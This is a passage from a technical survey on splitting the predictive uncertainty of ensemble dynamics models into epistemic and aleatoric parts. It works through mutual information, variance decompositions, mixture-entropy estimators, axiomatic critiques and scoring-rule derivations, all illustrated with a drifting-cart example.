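$H(\mathcal{W})$ is the entropy of the current distribution over weights, and $H(\mathcal{W} \mid x')$ is its entropy after the agent has seen the next state. The epistemic part of the entropy split is therefore the information the agent expects to gain about the weights by trying the action and observing the outcome. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* (2022) calls this expected information gain and credits the term to Lindley's 1956 work.

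We can check this with the drifting cart, whose drift has a variance of $0.04/n$ after $n$ observations and $0.04/(n+1)$ after one more. The entropy of the drift therefore falls by $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/n)$, which equals the mutual information computed earlier from the cart's predictions.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) wanted a rule for choosing which data to collect. In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, they started from the expected drop in the entropy of the weights and arrived at the entropy split. Applying the rule directly would require a new posterior over thousands of weights for every possible outcome. The equivalent form takes much less computation because it needs only the network's current predictions of the next state, which has a handful of dimensions.

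Successive observations in the same place give overlapping information. For the cart, the second observation gives 0.35 nats and the third 0.20. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) describes such diminishing returns as a general property of information gain in Gaussian processes. An agent that plans ten recordings at once and scores each one separately will therefore overestimate the batch's total information gain.

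The expectation is also over outcomes that the model itself predicts. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. After 10,000 observations on the two-slope floor, the one-number drift model would give a mutual information of 0.00005 nats for another observation, although its drift is 10 cm off everywhere. In *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019) try to account for such errors by adding a flexible correction to the ensemble's prediction and another to its noise distribution. They count the extra mutual information from these corrections as structural uncertainty. This works only as far as the corrections can represent the error.

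Finally, information about the weights may not help the agent. If the cart only drives near a ledge, a recording that shows how it behaves in a far corner still counts in full. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* also covers a variant, expected predictive information gain, that counts only information about predictions at inputs the designer chooses.

### What each measure answers

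If each of the five members is equally likely to be right about the cart's average movement, the ensemble's mean prediction of 1.0 m has a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{0.02}$ m, or about 14 cm, on both floors. An agent that needs to know how far its mean prediction could be from the true average should use this measure of disagreement between members.

Mutual information measures how much the agent can expect to learn from a recording. If we treat the five means as draws from a Gaussian with variance 0.02, Bayes' rule gives the variance that remains after one recording. On the smooth floor, it falls by a third, to 0.0133. On the rough floor, it falls by only 5%, to 0.0190, and the agent would need ten recordings to match one on the smooth floor.

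| | Smooth floor | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted noise variance (m²) | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement (m²) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total variance (m²) | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Disagreement as a share of total variance | 33% | 5% |
| Upper bound on mutual information (nats) | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Epistemic variance after one more recording (m²) | 0.0133 | 0.0190 |

An agent with time for one recording should therefore make it on the smooth floor, and this is the reasoning behind using mutual information as an exploration bonus. If an agent has to cross one of the floors now, it faces 14 cm of possible error on the rough floor, no matter how slowly further recordings would reduce its ignorance there.

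The two measures rank inputs differently only because the noise varies from input to input. When the noise is constant, $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \text{disagreement}/\text{noise})$ increases with disagreement, so both measures give the same ranking. For a Gaussian process with constant noise, the input with the largest information gain is exactly the one with the largest posterior variance. Choosing between the measures is thus largely a matter of whether to divide disagreement by the noise.

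For classification, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the mutual information of a well-specified classifier falls as $1/n$ with the number of training examples. With two classes, its leading term is the variance of the predicted probability $p$ divided by $2p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the outcome, this term is the epistemic variance over twice the noise variance. The Gaussian formula reduces to the same expression when the ratio of epistemic to noise variance is small.

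Mutual information also reflects uncertainty about the noise level, while the spread of the means does not. If two members both predict 1.0 m, one with a noise variance of 0.01 and the other with 0.07, an outcome of 1.6 m would be strong evidence for the second. Kirsch expects the measures to diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails, or when noise varies strongly. Both measures violate some of the axioms theorists have proposed for epistemic uncertainty.

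### Estimating the entropy of a mixture

The variance split can be computed using only averages. In the entropy split, each Gaussian member's entropy has a closed-form formula, but the mixture's entropy involves the average of the logarithm of a sum, which doesn't simplify.

Monte Carlo sampling is the most direct solution. It draws $K$ outcomes from the mixture, computes the mixture's log density at each, and averages. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, note that this estimate is unbiased but takes a lot of computation, because each sample's density must be computed under every member. The estimate can also be too noisy. For a roughly Gaussian prediction, the log density has a standard deviation of about 0.71 nats across samples, so 1,000 samples leave a standard error of 0.022 nats, nearly as large as the rough floor's mutual information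 of 0.024 nats. Averaging the log ratio between a member's density and the mixture's density, instead of estimating the total entropy alone, would reduce the error to about 0.007 nats.

A network with a latent input usually has no density formula, only a way to generate samples. For this case, Depeweg and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimate in both 2017 and 2018. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, gives the standard version as

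$$\hat{H} = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \ln V_d + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \epsilon_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $d$ the number of output dimensions, $\epsilon_i$ the distance from sample $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $V_d$ the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the logarithm for large arguments. Samples lie close together where the density is high, so short distances mean low entropy. The researchers estimate the total entropy from outcomes sampled with new weights each time. They then estimate the entropy of outcomes sampled with one fixed set of weights, and repeat this for many sets. The total entropy minus the average of the fixed-weight entropies is the mutual information, which is the epistemic part.

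This works well in one or two dimensions but degrades quickly as the dimension grows. Delattre and Fournier (2016), in *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator*, expand the bias in powers of $N^{-2/d}$. If the first term dominates, halving the bias takes twice as many samples with two output dimensions, but 45 times as many with eleven. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) shows that the bias generally prevents the basic estimator from being efficient in four or more dimensions, and develops a weighted version to correct the bias.

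Kolchinsky and Tracey avoid sampling altogether by comparing the members in pairs. For an ensemble with equal weights, their method gives

$$\hat{I}_D = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-D(p_i, p_j)}\right)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two members' distributions are. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is an upper bound on the mutual information. If $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much the two distributions overlap, the result is a lower bound. Both distances have closed forms for Gaussians. When two members have equal noise variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\Delta$ apart, they are $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ and $\Delta^2/8\sigma^2$.

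For the cart, these bounds put the mutual information between 0.12 and 0.38 nats on the smooth floor and between 0.012 and 0.049 nats on the rough one. The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the mutual information is certain to be higher on the smooth floor. The lower bound also applies to the two members that agree on the mean but not on the noise, and shows that their mutual information is at least 0.098 nats.

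The simpler Gaussian bound was much tighter for the cart, but it becomes loose when the members form separate groups. Suppose two members predict 0 m and two predict 10 m, all with a noise variance of 0.04. One observation would show only which pair is right, so the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Both pairwise bounds give 0.69, while the Gaussian bound gives 3.2. Kolchinsky and Tracey prove that their bounds become exact when every two members are either nearly identical or far apart. In their tests on mixtures of 100 Gaussians, the bounds were loosest when members partly overlapped, as the cart's do.

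A plain average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members is even simpler. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as a measure in its own right that is never smaller than the mutual information. With equal noise variances, it reduces to disagreement divided by noise, which is 0.5 on the smooth floor and 0.05 on the rough one. It has no upper limit, so one member with a very small predicted variance can dominate the average. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence as a remedy for classifiers. It is less convenient for Gaussian members because it requires the entropy of a mixture of two Gaussians, which again has no closed form.

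### What a small ensemble does to the estimates

Five members are a small sample of the plausible models. If they were independent draws from a posterior, their disagreement as defined above would average 80% of the posterior variance, because the members lie closer on average to their own mean than to the posterior mean. Dividing by $M - 1$ instead of $M$ corrects this and would raise the cart's disagreement from 0.02 to 0.025.

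The mutual information has no such simple correction. Its estimate takes the logarithm of an average over members, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, explains that passing an unbiased average through a nonlinear function produces bias. The direction of the bias depends on whether the average includes the member that generated the outcome. In an ensemble it does, and *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) proves that the expected estimate then rises with the number of samples, so small ensembles underestimate the mutual information on average. If the true ratio of epistemic to noise variance were 0.5, the mutual information would be 0.20 nats, but five members would give at most 0.17 on average. If the average used only fresh weight samples, without the one that generated the outcome, the estimate would be too high instead.

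*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) gives the bias as proportional to $1/M$, so going from five members to ten would roughly halve it. Drawing more weight samples from a Bayesian neural network requires only more forward passes, but each extra ensemble member is another network to train. Sampling more outcomes reduces the random error but not this bias.

Ensemble members are not really draws from a posterior, either. Jain and Bates study an estimator that retrains a classifier on randomly reweighted versions of its data, and prove that it approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate. They then divide the estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the random seed of each training run. In their experiments, most of the total came from the seeds, and ordinary deep ensembles, which vary only the seed, captured that part.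 They suggest this explains why deep ensembles work well. Seeds can't account for most of the total in every dynamics model, since changing the seed produces no disagreement in the one-number drift model.

### Several outputs with different units

A dynamics model predicts several quantities, such as position in metres and speed in metres per second, so the variance split produces two matrices: the average of the members' noise covariances and the covariance of their means. The second matrix is usually reduced to a single number by summing its diagonal, but that sum depends on the units. If the disagreement is 0.02 m² in position and 0.05 (m/s)² in speed, speed contributes more to the sum. If position is measured in centimetres instead, its term becomes 200 cm² and speed contributes almost nothing. Dividing each variable by its spread in the training data removes the units, but the weighting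 then depends on which data the agent has collected.

Mutual information doesn't have this problem. Changing metres to centimetres adds $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, to both the total entropy and the expected conditional entropy, so their difference stays the same. The entropies themselves have no absolute meaning. On the smooth floor they are about 0.01 and −0.19 nats in metres, so their difference, the epistemic part, is larger than the total, and quoting it as a percentage would be meaningless. Estimates of mutual information can still depend on units, for example when they use nearest-neighbour distances that combine metres and metres per second.

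Adding up the mutual information of each variable double-counts the epistemic uncertainty that the variables share. Suppose position and speed each have a disagreement half as large as their noise variance, and members that predict a farther position also predict a proportionally higher speed. If the noise in the two variables is independent, the separate bounds add up to 0.41 nats, but the joint bound is only 0.35, because observing either variable already gives some information about which member is right.

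Dividing by the noise also has a drawback, because it favours variables with very little noise. If a third variable had a disagreement of only 0.0001 and a noise variance of 0.000001, it alone would contribute 1.6 nats, the most that five members can produce. The agent might then spend its time measuring a variable that doesn't affect where the cart goes.

### Tests in active learning

The first evidence that the entropy split could help with complicated noise came from active learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses its next training data. In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on three small problems, using Bayesian networks with a latent input and two hidden layers of 20 units.

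In the heteroscedastic problem, where the noise level varies with the input, outcomes followed $7\sin(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $3|\cos(x/2)|$. The 750 training inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with few in between. The estimated mutual information was high in the gaps, as it should be, but the total entropy did not distinguish them from the well-sampled regions. In the bimodal problem, each outcome came from $10\sin(x)$ or $10\cos(x)$ with equal probability, plus noise, and the data thinned out towards the right. Here, both mutual information and total entropy rose towards the right.

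The third problem was Wet-Chicken, the canoe benchmark, with 7,500 random transitions. Mutual information was highest in a corner beside the waterfall, although the data were scarcest in a corner at the other end of the river. The researchers attribute this to the canoe returning to the start when it goes over the edge, which makes the dynamics there harder to learn. A learner guided only by a count of nearby data would have sampled the sparse corner instead of the more informative one beside the waterfall.

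They then used the networks to select training data over 150 iterations, adding a batch from a random pool each time, and repeated every run five times. One learner selected the inputs with the highest mutual information, and another selected those with the highest total entropy. A Gaussian process, which assumes constant Gaussian noise, also selected by total entropy. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better.

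| Problem | Network, mutual information | Network, total entropy | Gaussian process, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Bimodal | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-Chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped on the two problems where total entropy was a poor guide to where to collect data. On Wet-Chicken, the gain of 0.61 corresponds to about 1.8 times the probability density on a typical test outcome. The cart example shows why the separation helps, since total entropy would send the agent to the rough floor, where the variance is 0.42, while mutual information would send it to the smooth floor. The Gaussian process scores are weak evidence about the separation, because that model can't represent the noise in any of the three problems, regardless of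 how its data is chosen.

The comparison also lacks a learner that chooses by disagreement alone, so it supports separating out the noise but doesn't show that mutual information is better than the variance split. The quality of the split also depended on the inference method. It resembled the result of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow reference method, when the divergence setting was $\alpha = 1$, but not with $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting used for the 2016 policy results, or with standard variational inference.

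Five years later, Berry and Meger ran similar tests on simulated robots with up to 257 outputs (*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, 2023). They used normalizing flows, networks that pass a Gaussian through a learned invertible function to produce more complex distributions. The five ensemble members shared this function and differed only in the Gaussian. Because mutual information doesn't change under an invertible function, they could compute the pairwise bounds from the Gaussians. Each learner started with 200 transitions and added ten more in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the final root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over ten runs.

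| Task (outputs) | Random choice | Monte Carlo | Pairwise, Kullback–Leibler | Pairwise, Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (3) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hopper (11) | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Ant (32) | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Humanoid (257) | 6.59 | 10.71 | 3.40 | 3.37 |

On Pendulum and Hopper, any estimate of mutual information was far better than random choice, and the choice of estimator hardly mattered. On Ant, none of the estimators helped much. On Humanoid, Monte Carlo did worse than random choice, while the pairwise bounds halved the error. Part of that difference may come from the set-up. Monte Carlo was so slow on Humanoid that Berry and Meger used it to score only 100 candidate inputs per round, compared with 10,000 for the pairwise bounds, which ran ten to a hundred times faster. The bounds are biased, but a learner that only ranks candidates can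 still use them if the bias preserves the order, as it did in Berry and Meger's checks.

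## Formal objections to the decompositions

Both splits are exact as arithmetic. The objections concern what the terms mean, and one way to examine that is to write down properties that any measure of uncertainty ought to have and then look for counterexamples. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, did this for classification. Their learner has a belief about the probabilities of the classes, and the belief is itself a probability distribution. They propose these axioms:

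- No uncertainty is negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the probabilities.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the belief is uniform.
- Spreading the belief out around the same average never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
- Shifting the belief towards equal probabilities, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty.
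- Shifting the belief anywhere, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

### Counterexamples with coins

The table applies the entropy split to five beliefs about a coin. Entropies are in bits, and the last column is the variance of the chance of heads under each belief.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the chance |
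|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Total entropy depends only on the average chance of heads, so it is one bit for all four beliefs centred on 0.5, however spread out they are. That breaks the strict spreading axiom. Mutual information is highest for the coin with two heads or two tails, not for the uniform belief. It also changes when the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 moves up by 0.15, although the learner knows the chance of heads just as precisely as before. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 bits for the shifted belief, but the formula gives 0.043, so the effect is much smaller than they report.)

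Conditional entropy also violates an axiom. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/3 to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and 2/3 to one that lands heads 15% of the time. Adding ten percentage points to both moves the average chance of heads from 40% to 50%, so under the axiom aleatoric uncertainty should not fall. But conditional entropy falls from 0.563 to 0.541 bits, because the first coin is now certain to land heads.

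One of the published violations is a mistake. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information breaks the spreading axiom, but the axiom applies only when the average chance of heads stays fixed, and in their example that average moves from 0.7 to 0.5. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) proves that mutual information satisfies the weak version of the axiom. Mutual information is the average divergence of the possible coins from the average coin. With the average coin fixed, this divergence is a convex function of the chance of heads, so extra spread can't reduce mutual information.

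Two of the axioms also conflict, so no measure can satisfy both. Replacing each possible chance of heads $h$ in the uniform belief with 1 (with probability $h$) or 0 (otherwise) keeps the average the same, so it is a spread. The result is the coin with two heads or two tails. Strict spreading therefore requires more epistemic uncertainty for that coin than for the uniform belief, but the other axiom requires the uniform belief to have the most.

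The axiom about the uniform belief is the less convincing of the two. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* that a uniform belief stops being uniform after a nonlinear change of scale. For example, a learner with a uniform belief about the cart's noise standard deviation doesn't have a uniform belief about the noise variance.

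Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are correct. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, a single toss reveals which, so there is a full bit to learn. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. This is a fair objection to calling it "epistemic uncertainty", but not to using it to choose experiments.

### Must total uncertainty be a sum?

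Wimmer and colleagues also argue against treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a learner has any data, epistemic and total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum value, as mutual information and total entropy do for a coin, the sum forces aleatoric uncertainty to be zero, even though the coin may well be random. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and should rise towards it as data arrive. In their experiments with growing training sets, the aleatoric estimate instead started high and fell in three of four cases.

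This argument applies only to measures with a common maximum, and variance in regression has no maximum. For the drifting cart with known noise, the sum of epistemic and aleatoric variance is correct at every sample size. After one observation, for example, it is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

In regression, the aleatoric estimate also depends on the learner's ignorance. The two networks that both predict 1.0 m give noise variances of 0.01 and 0.07. The aleatoric estimate is their average, 0.04, which neither network predicts and which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. This estimate can be wrong even though the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up exactly to the ensemble's variance.

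### Variance in place of entropy

Sale and colleagues propose variance as the remedy for classification. For each class $k$, they let $Y_k$ be 1 if the outcome belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and write $\Theta_k$ for the uncertain probability of the class. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_k) = \mathbb{E}[\Theta_k(1 - \Theta_k)] + \mathrm{Var}(\Theta_k)$$

The terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic parts, and a weighted sum over the classes gives one number for each part. The epistemic part doesn't change when a belief shifts, as the last two rows of the coin table show. In the example with the 90% and 15% coins, the aleatoric part rises from 0.115 to 0.125, as it should.

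Sale and colleagues state that their measures satisfy every axiom on the list except the one about the uniform belief, with equal weights and strict spreading. But their proof of strict spreading covers only epistemic uncertainty. Total variance for a coin is $\bar\theta(1 - \bar\theta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average chance of heads, so it is 0.25 for all four beliefs centred on 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues criticised entropy for the same insensitivity.

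The practical difference between variance and mutual information was small. Sale and colleagues tested how well each measure picked out images from unfamiliar datasets, using ensembles of five image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the two measures scored within 0.013 of each other on all four pairs of datasets.

### What holds for regression

Dynamics models predict continuous states, so the coin results don't carry over automatically. Bülte, Sale and colleagues adapted the axioms in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (2025). For Gaussian predictions, the belief is about a mean and a noise variance, and an ensemble is a belief that gives each member's mean-variance pair equal weight. No uniform belief exists over an unlimited range, so the adapted axioms use beliefs with infinite variance instead.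 The axiom about equal probabilities becomes a requirement that aleatoric uncertainty increase with the noise variance.

The table shows what holds for Gaussian members, with the weak version of spreading and the actual entropy of the mixture.

| Axiom | Variance split | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty is negative | Holds | Holds only for mutual information |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if the belief is a single Gaussian | Fails | Holds |
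| Beliefs with infinite variance have the most epistemic uncertainty | Holds | Fails |
| Aleatoric uncertainty increases with the noise variance | Holds | Holds |
| Spreading the belief never lowers epistemic uncertainty | Holds | Fails |
| Spreading the belief never lowers total uncertainty | Holds | Fails |
| Shifting the belief leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Holds | Holds for means, fails for noise variances |

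The variance split fails only one of these, and the two networks at 1.0 m are the counterexample. One predicts a noise variance of 0.01 and the other predicts 0.07, but the epistemic part is zero because their predicted means are equal. The variance split also fails strict spreading, since moving the two noise variances further apart while keeping their average at 0.04 changes neither the epistemic part nor the total. This is a serious gap for an agent near a ledge, because the safe margin depends on the noise level.

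The entropy split measures that ignorance as 0.16 nats of mutual information. But the total entropy is about 0.05 nats lower than if the agent were sure that the noise variance was 0.04, so becoming less sure of the noise lowers the total. This happens because the mixture has the same variance as that single Gaussian, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

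Mutual information can fall when a belief about the mean spreads out, which can't happen with coins. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 m² and the agent thinks the cart's average position could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m. One recording would narrow this range considerably, and the mutual information is about 2.5 nats. If the agent instead thinks the average is either 0 or 10 m, the belief has spread to the ends of the range, but one recording can only show which end is correct, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The epistemic variance rises from 8.3 to 25 m². The proof by Sale and colleagues fails here because the average prediction for a coin depends only on the mean of the belief, while the average of Gaussian predictions depends on the belief's whole shape.

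These results for spreading are less favourable to entropy than those reported by Bülte and colleagues. Bülte and colleagues compute total uncertainty as the entropy of a single Gaussian with the members' average mean and average noise variance, not as the entropy of the mixture. For the five members on the smooth floor, their formula for epistemic uncertainty gives 0.25 nats, but the mutual information is at most 0.20.

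Their other objections to entropy are unaffected. A heavy-tailed belief about the drift can have infinite variance and still lie almost entirely within a millimetre of its centre, so there is almost nothing to learn from a noisy recording. The smooth and rough floors are also a counterexample to the shifting axiom. The rough floor adds 0.36 to every member's noise variance, and the mutual information drops even though the members disagree as much as they do on the smooth floor. This drop is a fault if mutual information is used to measure how far off the mean prediction could be, but not if it is used to decide where to record.

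A good score on these axioms isn't independent evidence for variance, though. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) object that Bülte and colleagues define "more aleatoric uncertainty" as higher variance, so variance is bound to pass. In Goring and colleagues' ordering, a distribution becomes more uncertain when probability moves from where it is dense to where it is sparse. They measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. For the cart's noise and a share of 68%, that region is an interval 40 cm long.

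Their measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty satisfy their axioms, but their ordering also suits their measure. Their total multiplies the aleatoric size by a penalty for the mismatch between the predicted and true distributions, rather than being a sum. An agent can't compute this penalty without knowing the true distribution. The theory also excludes distributions that give a single point positive probability, such as the canoe's, which has a 37.5% chance of restarting exactly at the origin.

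### Seven quantities under two labels

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which became an ICML paper in 2025, make a more basic objection. Researchers use the word "aleatoric" for four quantities:

- the entropy of the training data
- the entropy of the real outcomes on which someone evaluates the model
- the model's conditional entropy now
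- the entropy its predictions would still have after unlimited data, which Bickford Smith and colleagues call irreducible

The term "epistemic" is used for three quantities: the entropy of the weights, the mutual information, and the reducible entropy, which is the model's current entropy minus its irreducible entropy.

A model's irreducible entropy can differ from the entropy of the real outcomes even with unlimited data. On the floor with two slopes, the model with a single drift parameter ends up with a noise variance of 0.05, while the true value is 0.04. Its irreducible entropy is therefore 0.11 nats higher than the entropy of the real outcomes in either half of the room.

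With limited data, conditional entropy is only an estimate of the irreducible entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that it is the best estimate under squared loss if the model's belief is right, and that mutual information is the corresponding estimate of the reducible entropy. The two estimates have the same sum as the true values, so overestimating one means underestimating the other by the same amount.

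The best estimate can still be far off. For the two networks that disagree about the noise, the mutual information is 0.16 nats. If the true noise variance is 0.01, learning it would lower the model's entropy by 0.64 nats. If it is 0.07, learning it would raise the entropy by 0.33 nats. The mutual information is the average reduction across these two cases, and it isn't close to the change in either. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the estimates can be accurate when the noise is constant and known, as in the first cart example, but they cite tests of Bayesian deep learning in which the estimates were severely at odds with the changes that more data brought.

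Lower entropy doesn't guarantee lower error. After four observations of the cart with known noise, the next one has an expected information gain of 0.11 nats whatever the true drift is, but the expected change in error depends on the true drift. If the current estimate is exactly right, another noisy observation can only move it away from the truth, and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.0016 m². If the estimate is 20 cm off, the expected squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0272 m². Averaged over the agent's belief, it falls from 0.01 to 0.008 m², but this average is guaranteed to be meaningful only if the model is correct. An agent that treats expected information gain as progress will therefore overrate some recordings and underrate others, even with perfect inference.

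Separate names for the seven quantities would solve the confusion over labels. They would not make the estimates any more accurate.

### Deriving the measures from a loss

One reply to the axioms is to define the two uncertainties by the penalty for a bad prediction. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty. The expected penalty of any prediction is then the expected penalty of predicting the true distribution plus an excess for predicting something else. Hofman and colleagues use the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty in classification.

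*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to continuous outcomes. Squared error gives the variance split and the logarithmic score gives the entropy split. A third rule, the continuous ranked probability score, compares cumulative distributions and gives results in the units of the outcome. Applied to the five cart predictions pair by pair, it gives an epistemic uncertainty of 5.2 cm on the smooth floor and 1.8 cm on the rough one, a ratio of about three, compared with one for variance and about eight for mutual information. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) builds a wider family of measures for predictions with several outputs. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that measures similarity between outcomes, and this choice controls properties such as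 sensitivity to rare extremes.

This answers much of the axiomatic criticism. The measures violate different axioms because they correspond to different losses, and a designer who knows how harmful different errors are can choose a measure to match. The choice affected results in tests by Fishkov and colleagues. When a model could abstain on its most uncertain inputs, the epistemic measure based on squared error did better than the one based on the logarithmic score (0.325 against 0.397, where lower is better). The logarithmic measure was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (0.827 against 0.820, where higher is better).

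Some goals have no suitable loss function. Goring and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that no scoring rule always makes the most likely outcome the best prediction, so an agent that plans for the single most likely next state has no loss-based measure of uncertainty.

The reply also doesn't address the problem of estimation. The excess penalty depends on the true distribution, which the agent doesn't know and has to replace with an estimate. Under squared error, comparing every member with every other gives 0.04 m² on the smooth floor, comparing the ensemble's mean with each member gives 0.02 m², and comparing the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean gives zero. All three calculations use only the five members' predictions as evidence about the cart. If all five members are wrong in the same way, every scoring rule gives an epistemic uncertainty that is too low.

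### One member or the whole ensemble?

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, go further and argue that uncertainty measures don't need axioms at all, because they follow from the choice of a loss and of what to deploy. Ordinary risk scores the model's prediction on real outcomes. They reverse the roles and score the true distribution on outcomes drawn from the model, which they call subjective risk. For squared error, with true mean $\mu^*$ and an outcome $\hat{y}$ drawn from a randomly chosen member, it splits into

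$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu^* - \hat{y})^2\right] = (\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2$$

The first term is the bias of the ensemble's mean, and the last two are the usual epistemic and aleatoric estimates. If the cart's true average position on the smooth floor is 1.3 m instead of the predicted 1.0 m, the terms are 0.09, 0.02 and 0.04. The logarithmic loss gives the mutual information and conditional entropy in the same way. On this account, the sum of the two usual estimates is the subjective risk, which leaves out the bias.

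The split also depends on what the designer deploys. If the agent will use one member but doesn't yet know which, disagreement between members is uncertainty about that choice and adds a separate epistemic term of 0.02. If it will use the whole mixture, no choice remains, and the mixture is a single distribution with a variance of 0.06, all of which Alamri and colleagues would conventionally count as aleatoric. The total risk is 0.15 in both cases. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) had already separated the uncertainty of selecting a model from that of a model chosen in advance.

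For an agent that can collect data, the second label is misleading. The 0.02 comes from not knowing the cart's true average movement, and more recordings would reduce it whether the agent deploys one member or all five. If the agent treated the whole 0.06 as noise, it would stop exploring too early. Alamri and colleagues recover a reducible part for the whole ensemble by asking how much its prediction would vary if it had trained on a different dataset. But an agent has only one dataset, so it would again have to estimate that variation, for example by resampling. Their argument does show that the formula for disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if we assume that the members represent what the agent doesn't know about the dynamics.

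The bias term is the more useful part of the account for dynamics models, because it makes explicit the error that all members share. The agent can't compute this term from the ensemble, but new recordings provide some evidence of it. In the example, if the true noise variance is 0.04, the ensemble mean would have an average squared error of 0.13, more than twice the predicted variance of 0.06. This error shows that the prediction is wrong but not why, since an accurate mean with a noise variance of 0.13 would produce the same error. The agent can distinguish the two explanations by repeating the same action from the same state, because the average outcome would be 30 cm from a biased prediction but close to an accurate one. It can't do this for states it has never visited.

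## How training mixes the two estimates

If every member of an ensemble predicts a position 30 cm short on the smooth floor, the average squared error is 0.13 m², although the noise variance is only 0.04 m². Training moves each network's variance output to 0.13 m², and the variance split classifies all of it as aleatoric. Entanglement is when a change in one kind of uncertainty wrongly moves the estimate of the other, as it does here.

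### Predicted noise absorbs model error

Hold the mean prediction for one state and action fixed at $\mu$, however poor it is, and call the predicted variance $s$. Leaving out the constant, the average likelihood loss is

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{2}\log s + \frac{E}{2s}, \qquad E = \mathbb{E}\left[(x' - \mu)^2\right]$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{s - E}{2s^2}$$

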